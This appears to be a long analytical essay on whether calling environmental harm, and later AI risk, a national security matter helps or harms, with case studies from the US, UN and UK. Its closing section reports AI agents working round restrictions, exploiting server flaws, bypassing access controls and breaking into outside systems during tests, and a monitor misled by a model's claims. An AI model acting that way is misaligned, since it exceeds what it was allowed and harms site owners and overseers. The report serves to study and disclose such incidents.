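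It also complicates Trombetta's account of the cause. After 2001, terrorism gave armies and intelligence agencies a strong reason to think about uncertain future dangers. A defence ministry that writes about risk and resilience may have learned the vocabulary from counterterrorism and later applied it to floods.

### Protecting people or ecosystems

Other writers have tried to redefine security by changing what it protects. The United Nations Development Programme popularised the term "human security" in 1994. The term covers "freedom from fear", meaning mainly safety from violence, and "freedom from want", which includes protection from poverty and disease.

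Hough makes a recent case for this approach. He agrees with the sceptics that armed forces are often the wrong people to respond to environmental harm, but he blames this on the idea of national security, not on security in general. He argues that security is a condition of people and that the word does not belong to states or their armies. Ecologists who reject the security label because they dislike militarism should therefore have much less to fear from a version focused on human vulnerability.

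Hough's best example is a resolution on climate change that Ireland and Niger proposed to the UN Security Council in 2021. Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Hough points out that the draft was mainly about war. In fewer than 2,000 words it used "conflict" 24 times and "peace" 34 times, and Ireland's representative said it dealt with climate risks affecting conflicts already on the Council's agenda, "no more, no less". India's delegate said the Council was the wrong place to discuss climate action. Hough concludes that India resisted treating climate change as a national security problem but did not dismiss the problem itself.

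That is a fair reading of what the Indian delegate said, but it does not show that a draft about human security would have passed. India would still have had reason to object to the Council as the venue, because it is not one of the five countries with a permanent veto there. Russia's large oil and gas exports gave it another reason to keep climate change off the agenda.

Hough gets one figure wrong when showing the scale of the danger. He cites a 2021 medical study to attribute five million deaths a year to abnormally warm temperatures, but the study counted deaths from cold as well as heat, and cold accounted for about nine in ten. His argument does not depend on this figure, since air and water pollution kill many more people.

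A more serious difficulty is that governments can use the language of human security for traditional purposes. Oels draws on a history of the idea by Mark Duffield and Nicholas Waddell, who found that its meaning shifted after the attacks of 2001, as governments in rich countries increasingly cared about the security of people in poor countries when it affected their own safety. Governments have also used human security to justify sending troops into states that fail to protect their populations.

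Matt McDonald (2015), in *Ecological Security*, goes further than Hough and would protect ecosystems themselves. He defines ecological security as the resilience of ecosystems, and he includes future generations and other species as well as vulnerable people alive today. This sets a much stricter standard for policy. A border fence or a sea wall may protect a nation from some effects of climate change, but it would do little for ecological security because it does not slow climate change.

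McDonald's approach is the furthest from Deudney's definition and probably the hardest to put into practice, because ecosystems cannot vote or lobby and most governments answer to citizens who want protection for themselves. Hough also raises a conceptual problem, which is that security usually concerns survival, but ecosystems rarely die. They change into something else, and people have to decide which changes count as losses. He thinks human and ecological security could still be compatible, provided people see themselves as part of the natural world they are protecting.

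### Security officials who take up the climate

In the earlier *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald criticised the Copenhagen School for focusing too narrowly on speeches by powerful people, the moment when they make them, and the naming of threats. Officials can also change what security means through years of planning and routine work that ministers don't announce.

Oels's 2012 study is about this routine work. She draws on the Paris School, a group of researchers who study the daily habits of police, soldiers and intelligence officers. Other scholars had concluded that the securitization of climate change had failed because governments took no emergency measures. Oels thinks they should have looked at the daily work of security organisations instead. In her view, concern about the climate was changing these organisations, a process she calls "climatization".

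Climatization works in two directions. Security officials apply their own methods to the climate, such as early-warning systems and worst-case scenarios. Security organisations also adopt methods from climate policy, including climate modelling and programmes that help people adapt. The first looks like the danger Deudney described, and the second like the change Trombetta hoped for.

Researchers developed ways of ranking countries by how badly climate change could hurt them, so that help would go where people needed it most. A 2003 study for the Pentagon proposed similar rankings to identify places that might produce migration or conflict. The same people could then be listed both as needing help and as a possible threat.

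The approaches differ in what they protect, how they protect it and who does the work:

| Approach | What it protects | Main means | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security (Deudney's sense) | A state and its people, from organised violence | Armed defence, deterrence, secrecy | Armed forces, intelligence agencies |
| Human security | Individuals and communities | Development, public health, less pollution | Civilian governments, aid agencies, the UN |
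| Ecological security | Ecosystems and everything that depends on them | Lower emissions, conservation | Anyone able to reduce the damage |
| Climatized security (Oels) | The flow of goods, people and resources around the world | Disaster management, adaptation, forecasting | Security officials and climate specialists |

The last row describes what Oels thinks was happening, while human and ecological security are proposals for what should happen. Oels argues that security officials often speak of vulnerable people but mainly want to prevent disasters from disrupting the world economy.

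Some governments may instead be protecting their society's way of life. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation*, argue that when people treat this as the thing under threat, climate policy shifts from rapid cuts in emissions to promises of future technology, such as large-scale intervention in the climate. These promises seem less threatening to established habits and identities. This is a problem for Trombetta's reply because the security language is about the environment but defends the behaviour that damages it, much as Wæver's point about the conservatism of security would suggest.

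### Floyd's case-by-case test

Rita Floyd rejects the idea that securitization is always good or always bad. In her E-IR essay, written around 2012, she argues that it is morally right when it meets three conditions:

1. The threat to survival is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
2. The referent object deserves protection, which it does only if it helps people meet their needs.
3. The response suits the threat, and the people who call for it are sincere.

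Floyd thought climate change did not yet meet the first condition in the West, so securitizing it there would have been unjustified. She recognised that low-lying island states might already meet the condition, and that the West might do so fairly soon.

Her approach has an advantage over a general argument about the word "security" because it distinguishes between declaring an emergency to evacuate an island and declaring one to silence protesters. But the conditions fit climate change less well than they fit a military attack. Floyd measures whether a response is proportionate partly by the capabilities of "the aggressor", and a warming climate has no aggressor. The first condition also creates a timing problem. Emissions cause warming that lasts for centuries, so by the time the threat to survival is beyond dispute, it may be too late to prevent it.

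Floyd has since argued, in *When is securitization morally required*, that securitization becomes a duty, and not merely permissible, only after less harmful options have been tried and have clearly failed. People could disagree about whether climate policy has reached that point. Emissions have risen through three decades of treaties, but they might have risen faster without the treaties.

In *Global climate security governance*, Floyd (2015) examines why organisations understand climate security differently. She argues that securitizing climate change does not necessarily make people safer, and that particular security organisations are likely to favour particular versions of the problem. Which organisation handles the problem may therefore matter as much as the words used to describe it.

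### How well the reply stands up

Trombetta's reply is hard to refute as it stands. She can say security is changing if a defence ministry responds to climate change by planning for floods, and that the change has not got that far yet if the ministry guards the border instead. The Copenhagen School's theory is equally hard to refute. When governments take no emergency measures, its followers say the securitization failed, so a peaceful outcome never counts as evidence against the theory.

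The claim that "security" can change its meaning is modest. Few people would deny it, and one good example would prove it. But a minister deciding whether to call a problem a security issue needs to know what usually follows, and Deudney's warning was also about what usually follows. To answer him, Trombetta would need to show that the label usually leads to prevention, and her European example cannot show that.

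There is also more evidence of new language than of new behaviour. Oels cites the conflict researcher Michael Brzoska's review of 24 national security strategies. Two-thirds of them recognised climate change as a threat, and most of these treated it as a matter of human security. Only the United States, Russia, Finland and the United Kingdom described it as a major danger that could lead to violent conflict. The strategies mainly recommended better disaster management, which is not what Deudney feared. But strategies only set out intentions, and armies were helping after floods long before anyone spoke of climate security. Oels admits that the changes she describes were at an early stage and hard to detect.

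Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues note that research on the securitization of climate change has largely concentrated on international policy. Diplomats' speeches are easy to obtain, but they contain little about who gets the money in a national ministry. Chmutina and her colleagues studied British national policy, though they too did so by analysing how people wrote and talked about it.

This work may not need the label "security". Fire regulations, vaccination and flood insurance all manage the conditions that make harm possible, and they do so without it. If Corry is right that risk politics is separate from security, a government could have all the benefits Trombetta describes without using the word.

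Trombetta's best answer is that people often succeeded in making the environment a political issue by first presenting it as a security issue. A study cited by Oels offers some support, finding that alarming language about the climate helped lead Germany in 1990 to adopt an ambitious target for cutting carbon dioxide. Experiments with voters have found that security language has little effect on support for climate policy, but it could still influence ministers or provide access to a defence ministry's satellites and budget. The value of that access depends on what the ministry then does, because understanding the climate may make an army more effective without reducing anyone's emissions.

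The reply refutes the claim that security must always mean emergency and enemies. It gives much weaker support for applying the word "security" to environmental problems, because it shows at most that the harm Deudney predicted can be avoided.

### Signs that would separate the two sides

Each side could say in advance what it expects to happen after a government adopts the label. Four things are fairly easy to observe:

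- **Who acts.** If Deudney is right, defence and intelligence agencies will gain control of decisions and money. If Trombetta is right, environmental, health and local agencies will lead, and security agencies will support them. Counting uniforms is not enough, because an army engineer may be repairing a dyke under a civilian plan.
- **Who is protected.** Official documents usually promise to protect everybody, so the best evidence comes from cases where interests conflict. A government that pays for patrols against migrants while cutting help for the places they come from is mainly protecting its own territory.
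- **How secret the work is.** Deudney's argument implies that officials will classify forecasts and spending that they used to publish. Trombetta's implies that they will share them, since farmers, builders and insurers cannot manage a risk they know nothing about. Some secrecy would be reasonable in either case, for example about weak points in the electricity grid.
- **Whether measures prevent or merely defend.** Cutting emissions reduces the danger itself, and a fence only keeps some of its effects out. Resilience is harder to classify. Trombetta counts it as part of the new kind of security, but a government could also use it as an excuse to let emissions rise and leave people to cope.

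To interpret these signs, a researcher would need to compare the same agencies before and after the label came into use, or compare similar countries that did and did not adopt it. Otherwise, an army that has always provided flood relief would seem to support Trombetta, and a ministry that has always been secretive would seem to support Deudney. The label may also change nothing except the documents, in which case both sides have overestimated its effect.

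## What governments did once the environment was a security matter

Governments have called environmental harm a security matter for more than thirty years, long enough to compare the results with the predictions. Deudney expected policy to become militarised and nationalist, with armed forces gaining money and control and politicians blaming foreigners. Trombetta expected security organisations to turn towards prevention. A third possibility is that the label changes little except official documents, and that a new government can remove it as easily as an earlier one added it.

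Evidence from the United States, the UN Security Council and the United Kingdom can help decide between these predictions. The relevant facts are who acted, what they spent or decided, and whether emissions or ecosystems changed as a result.

### Sam Nunn's $200 million

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed the $200 million for military environmental research that Deudney mentioned. As Federal Times' *Defense Dept. facilities can become a climate resilience test bed* (2020) recounts, he and Al Gore led the effort in Congress to create the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program (SERDP), which became law in November 1990.

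Under the U.S. Code, the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program (SERDP) had two main purposes. One was to develop technology that would help the Defense and Energy Departments meet their environmental obligations. The other was to find defence research that might be useful to outsiders and share it with them.

The first purpose soon dominated, because the armed forces had so much pollution of their own to clean up. According to Environmental Protection's *These Defense Programs Changed the Landscape of Environmental and Energy Technologies* (2019), the Defense Department originally expected to spend $5 billion to $10 billion cleaning up a few hundred sites but eventually identified more than 20,000. The standard method, pumping out polluted groundwater and treating it, was largely ineffective. Science Societies' *DoD research programs target environmental challenges* describes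 three decades of work on problems such as chemicals from weapons production and unexploded ammunition on training grounds. More recently, SERDP has also paid for research on wildfires and smoke.

The programme is small by military standards. Its budget was $60.7 million in 2014, according to the Department of Defense's *Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program (SERDP)* and an earlier Department of Defense budget document. The department requested $71.8 million for 2018, about 0.01% of the defence budget. Nunn's $200 million is roughly $380 million in 2018 dollars, so if he meant it as a yearly sum, the 2018 request was less than a fifth of what he wanted.

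In 1993 the Clinton administration set up a Pentagon office for environmental security. The office handled base clean-up, compliance with environmental law, conservation of military land, pollution prevention and technology development. Sherri Goodman, who ran it, wrote in Federal Times that research that looked promising in the laboratory was unlikely to be useful on a base. A second programme therefore tests new technology in the field.

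Deudney had worried about secrecy, and the Clinton years provide evidence on both sides. In 1995 Clinton declassified more than 800,000 old spy satellite photographs, partly because scientists could use them to study environmental change. But at the Kyoto climate talks in 1997, the Pentagon protected its own activities by successfully pressing for an exemption for emissions from multilateral military operations.

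The next administration dropped "environmental security" from the office's title in 2001, but the clean-up continued because bases still had to obey environmental law. That law was probably also the main reason the clean-up began. By the early 1990s, environmental regulations had begun to interfere with military readiness, so commanders needed better ways to deal with pollution whether or not anyone called it a security threat.

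### Climate in the American threat assessments

Climate change entered American national security policy in August 1991, under President George H. W. Bush. According to TIME, security officials first listed it as a threat in 2008. It later became a regular part of the annual threat assessment that the Director of National Intelligence gives Congress. Even in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the assessment included a warning that climate change and environmental damage were likely to "fuel competition for resources, economic distress, and social discontent".

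By 2021 climate change seemed to have a permanent place in US national security work. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that intelligence agencies had studied it for decades under both parties and that people increasingly accepted it as "part of the national security landscape", according to HSToday's *Climate Change Creating ‘Mix of Direct and Indirect Threats,’ Says Intelligence Assessment*. That autumn the Defense Department published its most comprehensive climate report so far, and the White House published one on climate and migration, according to NY1's *New climate threats force U.S. to reassess security, migration challenges* (2021).

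The main American climate law of this period had little to do with these warnings. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied mostly on tax credits for clean energy, and its supporters presented it mainly as a way to create jobs and lower household costs. Congress ended many of the credits early in 2025, so policies with an economic justification can be fragile too.

In March 2025, the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment left out climate change (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). This was the first such omission in more than a decade, according to *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026). Later that year Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, gutted the office that analysed climate and environmental issues for the National Intelligence Council. She accused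 the office of pursuing a "political agenda" that conflicted with the president's priorities.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) left climate change out again in its March assessment. It came closest in the section on border security, where it predicted in one sentence that extreme weather would indirectly drive migration, particularly from Central America, by making poor countries poorer and hungrier. The assessment therefore treated extreme weather as a danger only because it might bring more migrants to the United States.

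The assessment treats the Arctic similarly. Its section on the region covers Russia's 42 icebreakers, Russia's submarines and China's interest in new shipping routes. It describes sea lanes becoming "more accessible" but, as Sikorsky points out, does not explain that the ice is melting. The assessment still lists the rival states, but no longer lists the environmental change that was helping them. AI also has its own section, which is mostly about military uses and competition with China and briefly warns that humans must keep control of the machines.

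The assessment's foreword offers a possible defence of these choices: American officials should be "cautious about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". Deudney would probably agree. The assessment's focus on threats during the next year does not explain the change, even though climate change is slow, because earlier assessments also focused on the near future and still covered climate.

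Sikorsky thinks the explanation is political and that the United States is left with a blind spot. She works for an organisation that promotes research on climate and security, but the gutting of the office supports her view. This is not the desecuritization that Wæver recommended. The same administration was also withdrawing from international climate commitments, so it removed the security label without giving the problem to anyone else.

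SERDP, by contrast, continues. The Department of War's *SERDP / ESTCP*, published under the Pentagon's new name, still describes a programme that works with the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. SERDP deals mainly with problems the armed forces cannot ignore, and Congress created it by law. The U.S. Code requires its council to include a defence official "responsible for environmental security". Climate change had no such protection in the threat assessment, so a director could remove it without a vote.

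### The Security Council's first debate on climate

The United Kingdom brought climate change to the UN Security Council on 17 April 2007. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the debate, and more than 50 delegations spoke. She said the issue was one of "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world" rather than narrow national security (United Nations, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change*, 2007). This was an attempt at macrosecuritization, and it avoided the nationalism that Deudney feared.

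Many developing countries objected anyway, mostly because of who would make the decisions. The Council has 15 members, and five of them can veto its resolutions. The Group of 77 and China (2007), which represents most developing countries, complained before the debate that the Council was encroaching on the work of more representative UN bodies. Russia asked everyone to avoid panic, China said the Council lacked the necessary expertise, and Qatar said power within it was unbalanced.

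Under the UN climate treaty, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all should act but rich countries should do more. The Security Council has no such rule. Developing countries could reasonably worry that rich ones would use the Council to talk about dangers in Africa while avoiding promises to cut their own emissions or pay for help. South Africa told the meeting that the largest emitters could make conflict more likely by failing to do their share.

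Some of the poorest and most exposed countries disagreed with the Group of 77. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change was as dangerous to small islands as guns and bombs were to large nations. Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, another large group of mostly developing countries, had described climate change as a matter of peace and security in 2006. But China wanted the debate to be an exception with no formal outcome, and the British had promised not to seek a formal outcome.

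### The 2021 veto and its aftermath

The Council later began to mention climate in decisions about particular places, including Iraq and several African countries (PBS, *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*). In December 2021 Ireland and Niger tried to establish a general policy. Their draft resolution would have asked the UN Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of conflict prevention. It had 113 sponsors, the second-highest number in the Council's history according to Ganesan's *The UN Security Council and Climate Security* (2022).

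Twelve members voted for the draft resolution on climate-related security risk, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian ambassador argued that the draft distracted attention from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* also records complaints about rich countries. India, which also voted against the draft, wanted them to provide $1 trillion in climate finance and accused them of trying to avoid their responsibilities. China's ambassador warned against the "securitization of climate issues" and said the draft could give developed countries new excuses.

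Kenya voted for the draft but had refused to sponsor it without broader agreement. Its ambassador said that some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed a retreat from developed countries' commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier. He wanted to know what had changed since then.

These objections partly support Deudney's claim that the security label harms cooperation. The label did cause resentment, but most of the UN's members sponsored the draft in 2021, and the critics may have opposed any climate policy that let rich countries avoid paying. The resentment also came from foreigners who became suspicious of the governments using the label, whereas Deudney expected a security message to make the people who heard it suspicious of foreigners.

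Two researchers, Krampe and de Coning, predicted at the time that the veto would delay general recognition "for another year or two". Nearly five years later, the Council still has no general resolution on climate and security. It has made more progress in individual places, and Kyed and Chambers (2026) report in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* that climate concerns are now part of the work of 11 UN missions.

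The opposition has also changed. The United States sponsored the 2021 draft, and its ambassador said after the vote that the global movement "cannot be stopped". It later joined other Council members in a pledge to prioritise climate and security. By November 2025, however, its representative wanted the United Nations to go "back to basics", according to a UN summary. At the same meeting, China accepted that the Council could discuss the climate in particular conflicts, case by case. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) now considers American opposition a bigger obstacle than China's.

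The American representative also complained that one permanent member of the Council, evidently China, produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases and undercut its competitors. Deudney had feared this kind of complaint about a foreign polluter, but it came from a government that had stopped calling climate change a security threat. Rivalry between the two countries can produce such complaints even when climate change is not labelled a security threat.

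Outside the Council, more than 80 countries belong to a Group of Friends on Climate and Security. The Climate Security Mechanism is the UN body that coordinates this work. But its *CSM 2025 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that climate finance and related support still did not reach many of the communities most at risk.

### How Britain assessed the collapse of ecosystems

The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) applied the methods of an intelligence assessment to forests, reefs and mountains. It considered a "reasonable worst case", meaning a bad but plausible future that planners should prepare for, rather than the most likely outcome, although some of its judgements include probabilities.

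Officials chose the ecosystems in three steps:

1. They searched the scientific literature and found ten features that could make an ecosystem important to the United Kingdom.
2. They held five exercises with 81 experts, who suggested more features and then voted for the five that mattered most. The size of the possible impact came first, with 70 votes.
3. They mapped where these features occurred together and selected regions with at least three of the top five.

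The experts identified six critical regions, all outside Britain: the Amazon, the Congo Basin, the Himalayas, the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia, and the northern forests of Russia and Canada. They were choosing the features that would most affect the UK, so an ecosystem could be vital to the people living in it and still be left off the list.

Each main judgement has a confidence rating, which describes the quality of the evidence and not the likelihood of the event. The ratings differ a good deal between nature and politics:

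| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, meaning irreversible loss of function | High |
| Ecosystem decline threatens British security and prosperity | High |
| The resulting risks are likely to include instability, conflict, migration and competition between states | Moderate |
| Britain probably could not maintain its food security if countries began competing for food, unless it made its food supply much more resilient | Moderate |
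| Some ecosystems, such as South East Asian reefs, may start to collapse from 2030 (a chance of 40% to just under 50%) | Low |

The officials wrote that they had moderate confidence about the harm to people but lower confidence about the security risks. They were unsure how well societies would cope and how international politics would change by 2050. Their lower confidence about security fits the research on climate and conflict, and it suggests that the moderate rating for conflict and competition is slightly too high.

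The assessment therefore gives people more reason to worry about harvests than about invasions. Britain imports 40% of its food, and soya from South America provides 18% of its animal feed. The officials thought that protecting and restoring ecosystems would be easier, cheaper and more reliable than depending on new food technologies. An army could do little of that work, so the assessment is closer to Trombetta's idea of security than to Deudney's, even though it focuses on the British national interest.

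### The delay and what followed

The government published the assessment in January 2026, some time after officials had written it. It lists six "planetary boundaries", or safe limits on human pressure on the Earth, as crossed by 2023, and notes that a newer version of this research had since appeared. That version, published in September 2025, counted seven. British newspapers reported that the government had planned to release the assessment in October 2025 but that the prime minister's office had stopped it. Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, then requested it under freedom of information law.

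The delay gives some support to Deudney's worry about secrecy, though the reported motive was fear of political embarrassment, not of helping an enemy. Farmers, food companies and local councils could have used the information, and publishing it did no obvious damage to national security.

The British government mostly spent its money on other things. Its 2025 National Security Strategy described climate and nature as central to national security, but it also emphasised Russia and announced a large increase in defence spending, according to BISA's *The Climate Dimensions of the UK’s National Security Strategy 2025* (2026). Ministers had decided to pay for part of the increase by cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. In November 2025 Britain also declined to put public money into a new Brazilian-led fund that would pay countries to keep their rainforests standing, although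 the Amazon and the Congo Basin were both on the officials' list of critical regions.

After the assessment, the government turned mostly to advice and diplomacy. *Experts Join Forces for Security Impacts of Climate Change* (Evison, 2026) reports that security, military and academic experts began working with the government in June 2026 to prepare for climate change and the loss of nature. In November the government appointed a special envoy for climate security, according to *UK names a climate security envoy as island leaders warn* (ABC News, 2026). These steps may eventually lead to new policies, but neither protects forests by itself. British emissions had already fallen by about half since 1990, largely because power stations stopped burning coal.

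### Chatham House and the fires of 2026

In February 2026, Chatham House complained in *Climate security should be a bigger priority at the Munich Security Conference* that climate change "barely registers" in the report for Europe's main annual security conference. Six months later, in *Wildfires and extreme heat show climate change is now Europe’s biggest security*, it called for a security-based European approach to climate change. By then, a June heatwave had contributed to an estimated 10,000 deaths, and fires had burned more than 600,000 hectares that year.

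Under the proposal, governments would prepare for disasters, count climate spending as an investment in security, cut emissions faster, and involve the public in local plans. Armed forces would provide aircraft, engineers and other help when civilian services could not cope, but would not permanently replace underfunded fire brigades. The proposal is very close to what Trombetta hoped for, and it also deals with the cause of the problem, which many resilience plans leave out.

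The second goal depends most on the label. European members of NATO have promised to spend 5% of national income on defence by 2035, including up to 1.5% for broader needs such as infrastructure and resilience. Chatham House suggests that adapting to climate change could count towards this smaller share. The European Union needs to spend about €70 billion a year on adaptation, roughly 0.4% of its national income, so the smaller share could in principle cover all of it.

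But governments could also reach the target by relabelling sea walls and fire engines they were going to buy anyway. Chatham House mentions that its proposal could help governments meet their spending commitments. That is a good way to interest finance ministers, but it also gives them a reason to change only the accounts. A useful test would be whether total spending on adaptation rises faster than it did before.

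The economic case is also less simple than Chatham House suggests. Climate-related disasters cost the EU an average of €45 billion a year in direct losses between 2020 and 2024, less than the €70 billion it would spend on adaptation. The spending still makes sense if losses grow as the continent warms, or once deaths and indirect damage are included. Some measures are clearly good value, such as coastal defences that prevent more than €6 of damage per euro spent.

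The weakest part of the proposal is its discussion of terrorism. Arson in a very dry forest could be a devastating attack, and Russian strikes have started forest fires in Ukraine. As further evidence, Chatham House notes that France arrested almost 500 people on suspicion of starting fires in 2026, and that about 70% of those held by late July were accused of doing so deliberately. But people start fires for many reasons, and these figures do not show that any of those arrested were terrorists. Clearing dry vegetation helps against both arson and accidental fires, so the case for it doesn't depend on the threat of attack.

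The contrast between February and August also recalls Deudney's doubts about how long alarm can last. The summer's fires revived the subject more than any new idea about security did. If attention fades again during a wet winter, a proposal that depends on forest management and decades of steady spending will struggle.

### Which prediction fits best

The four American, UN and British cases differ most in what officials actually did:

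| Case | Who acted | Main result | Effect on emissions or ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERDP and military clean-up | Defence and energy officials | Research worth about $54 million to $72 million a year in 2014–18 | Cleaner military land, for which environmental law deserves much of the credit |
| US threat assessments | Intelligence analysts | Regular warnings, removed in 2025 | None visible |
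| UN Security Council | Diplomats and mission staff | Climate work in 11 missions, but no general resolution | None visible |
| British ecosystem assessment | Government officials and scientists | A public warning, expert advice and an envoy | None visible so far |

The third prediction fits this record best. The label produced much analysis but little policy, and in the United States a new administration removed it within months. Deudney's fear that soldiers would take over environmental policy has not come true. Trombetta was right that many officials would recommend prevention, but few had the money or authority to carry it out.

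Her larger claim, that environmental problems would change what security means, has also held up poorly. Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026), a review of security documents from several regions, found that most still focus on the state and its stability. They often mention threats to people's health and livelihoods as part of the problem, but less often address them with policies based on people's rights.

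Deudney could reply that nobody has really tested his warning, which was about what would happen if national-security thinking came to dominate environmental policy. It never did. No large country has given its defence ministry control over emissions, farming or forests. The security label did little good, and it may have been too weak to do much harm either. A government that put serious money and power behind it could still get the results he predicted.

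## Which AI risks fit the logic of national security

Many armed forces already buy AI and plan to fight with it, so Deudney's warning about nationalism and secrecy could matter more for AI than it did for the environment. How far the warning applies depends on the risk, because accidents, misuse and rivalry differ in who causes the harm and who could prevent it.

### Accident, misuse and rivalry

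Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Their examples include fake audio for political disruption and drones that could carry bombs to a target. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. People can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they do with Boeing and the two 737 MAX crashes.

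Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these two categories drew attention to the last step before the harm and away from the pressures that led to it. They added a third category, "structure", for the ways technology changes people's incentives and competition changes how people use technology. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War in this way, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Timetables were so tightly connected that a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all.

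One way to tell accidents, misuse and structural risks apart is to ask whether the danger would change if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to the system could not misuse it. A risk is structural if the danger would be about the same whoever was in charge. Among structural risks, rivalry between developers or states is the most relevant to national security. Others, such as monopolies and lost jobs, have little to do with war.

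*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the main international review of the evidence, uses similar categories. It drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match misuse and accident fairly well. But under systemic risks, the summary of the report by IISD, a sustainable development institute, mentions only labour markets and human autonomy, not competition between states. It lists loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, under malfunctions.

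*Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AI safety and security, divides accidents into mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, and misalignment, in which the system knows that its developer did not intend its actions. It describes a misaligned AI as "an adversary". If that is right, some AI accidents may fit the logic of national security better than pollution does.

### Deudney's criteria applied to AI

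Deudney compared environmental harm with military threats by type, source and scope, intention, and the organisations that deal with them. He then asked whether environmental harm would cause wars. His 1991 article was not about AI, so every entry in this table is an inference from those criteria.

| Criterion | Accident | Misuse | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of threat | A faulty product, possibly on a very large scale | Anything from petty fraud to mass killing | Military danger, plus commercial pressure to cut corners |
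| Source and scope | Victims may be anywhere, including the developer's own country | Attackers may be at home or abroad | Rival states are abroad, but rival companies are often in the same country |
| Intention | Developers intend no harm, but a system may work round their safeguards | Attackers intend harm or accept it | States and companies want an advantage, and the danger is a side effect |
| Suitable organisations | Developers, testers and regulators | Police and intelligence agencies, and everyone who runs a computer system | Armed forces and diplomats for states, regulators for companies |
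| Likelihood of causing war | Low, unless the victim mistakes an accident for an attack | Low for crime, higher for attacks by states | Highest of the three |
| Fit with national security | Poor | Partial | Good for military competition, poor for commercial competition |

### Ordinary accidents

Most AI accidents resemble pollution in the ways that mattered to Deudney. A company that sells a faulty medical AI system does not intend to hurt patients, and those patients may live in its own country or abroad. Soldiers could not help them, but engineers can test the system, managers can admit that it failed, and officials can keep it off the market.

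Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that specialists in accidents concentrate on making systems interpretable and robust. A system is interpretable if people can see roughly why it behaves as it does, and robust if it does not fail catastrophically when something unexpected happens. Both goals are easier to reach if developers share what they learn, and engineers in every country can learn from an accident in one. Nationalism would hinder this sharing, much as Deudney expected it to hinder cooperation on the environment.

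His contrast between organisations needs some adjustment for AI. Pollution comes from millions of farms, homes and vehicles, but a small number of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could cover much of the problem by inspecting a few of them. In this respect, AI is more like ozone-destroying chemicals than soil erosion.

These companies are also a little like the armed forces Deudney describes. They are secretive, leave decisions to a few people, and depend on expensive, specialised technology. Aviation is also a concentrated and technically difficult industry, and civilian investigators have made flying very safe, partly by publishing what went wrong after each crash. That is a reason not to put a secretive agency in charge of these companies, although a government might be tempted to do so because they resemble armed forces.

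### Systems that work round their limits

The comparison with pollution is weaker for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites during tests and everyday work. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or bypassed a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. It also submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

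Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It informed the agencies and briefed the White House. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose while Claude was doing work such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

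Unlike pollution, a persistent AI agent adapts to the defences against it, so designing those defences is more like guarding against a burglar than a flood. A developer who blocks one route has to expect the system to try another.

The system may still have no hostile aim. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected to the internet. The company blamed "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

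The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that cooperated to break into websites, including Australian government sites, while looking for information. They too were trying to complete a task. An attacker who wants secrets or a ransom is different, because better instructions will not make him stop.

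Better instructions sometimes help with AI agents. Anthropic thought that some of the failures in its October report might not have happened if the tasks had stated clearly which targets and actions were allowed. Developers can also rerun a model's decision with different evidence and retrain the model afterwards, which a general cannot do with an enemy. Anthropic restarted the September models from chosen points in the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and recorded what they did next. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

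These advantages have limits. In one simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time, which suggests that training can reduce the problem but had not yet solved it. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing around it was real.

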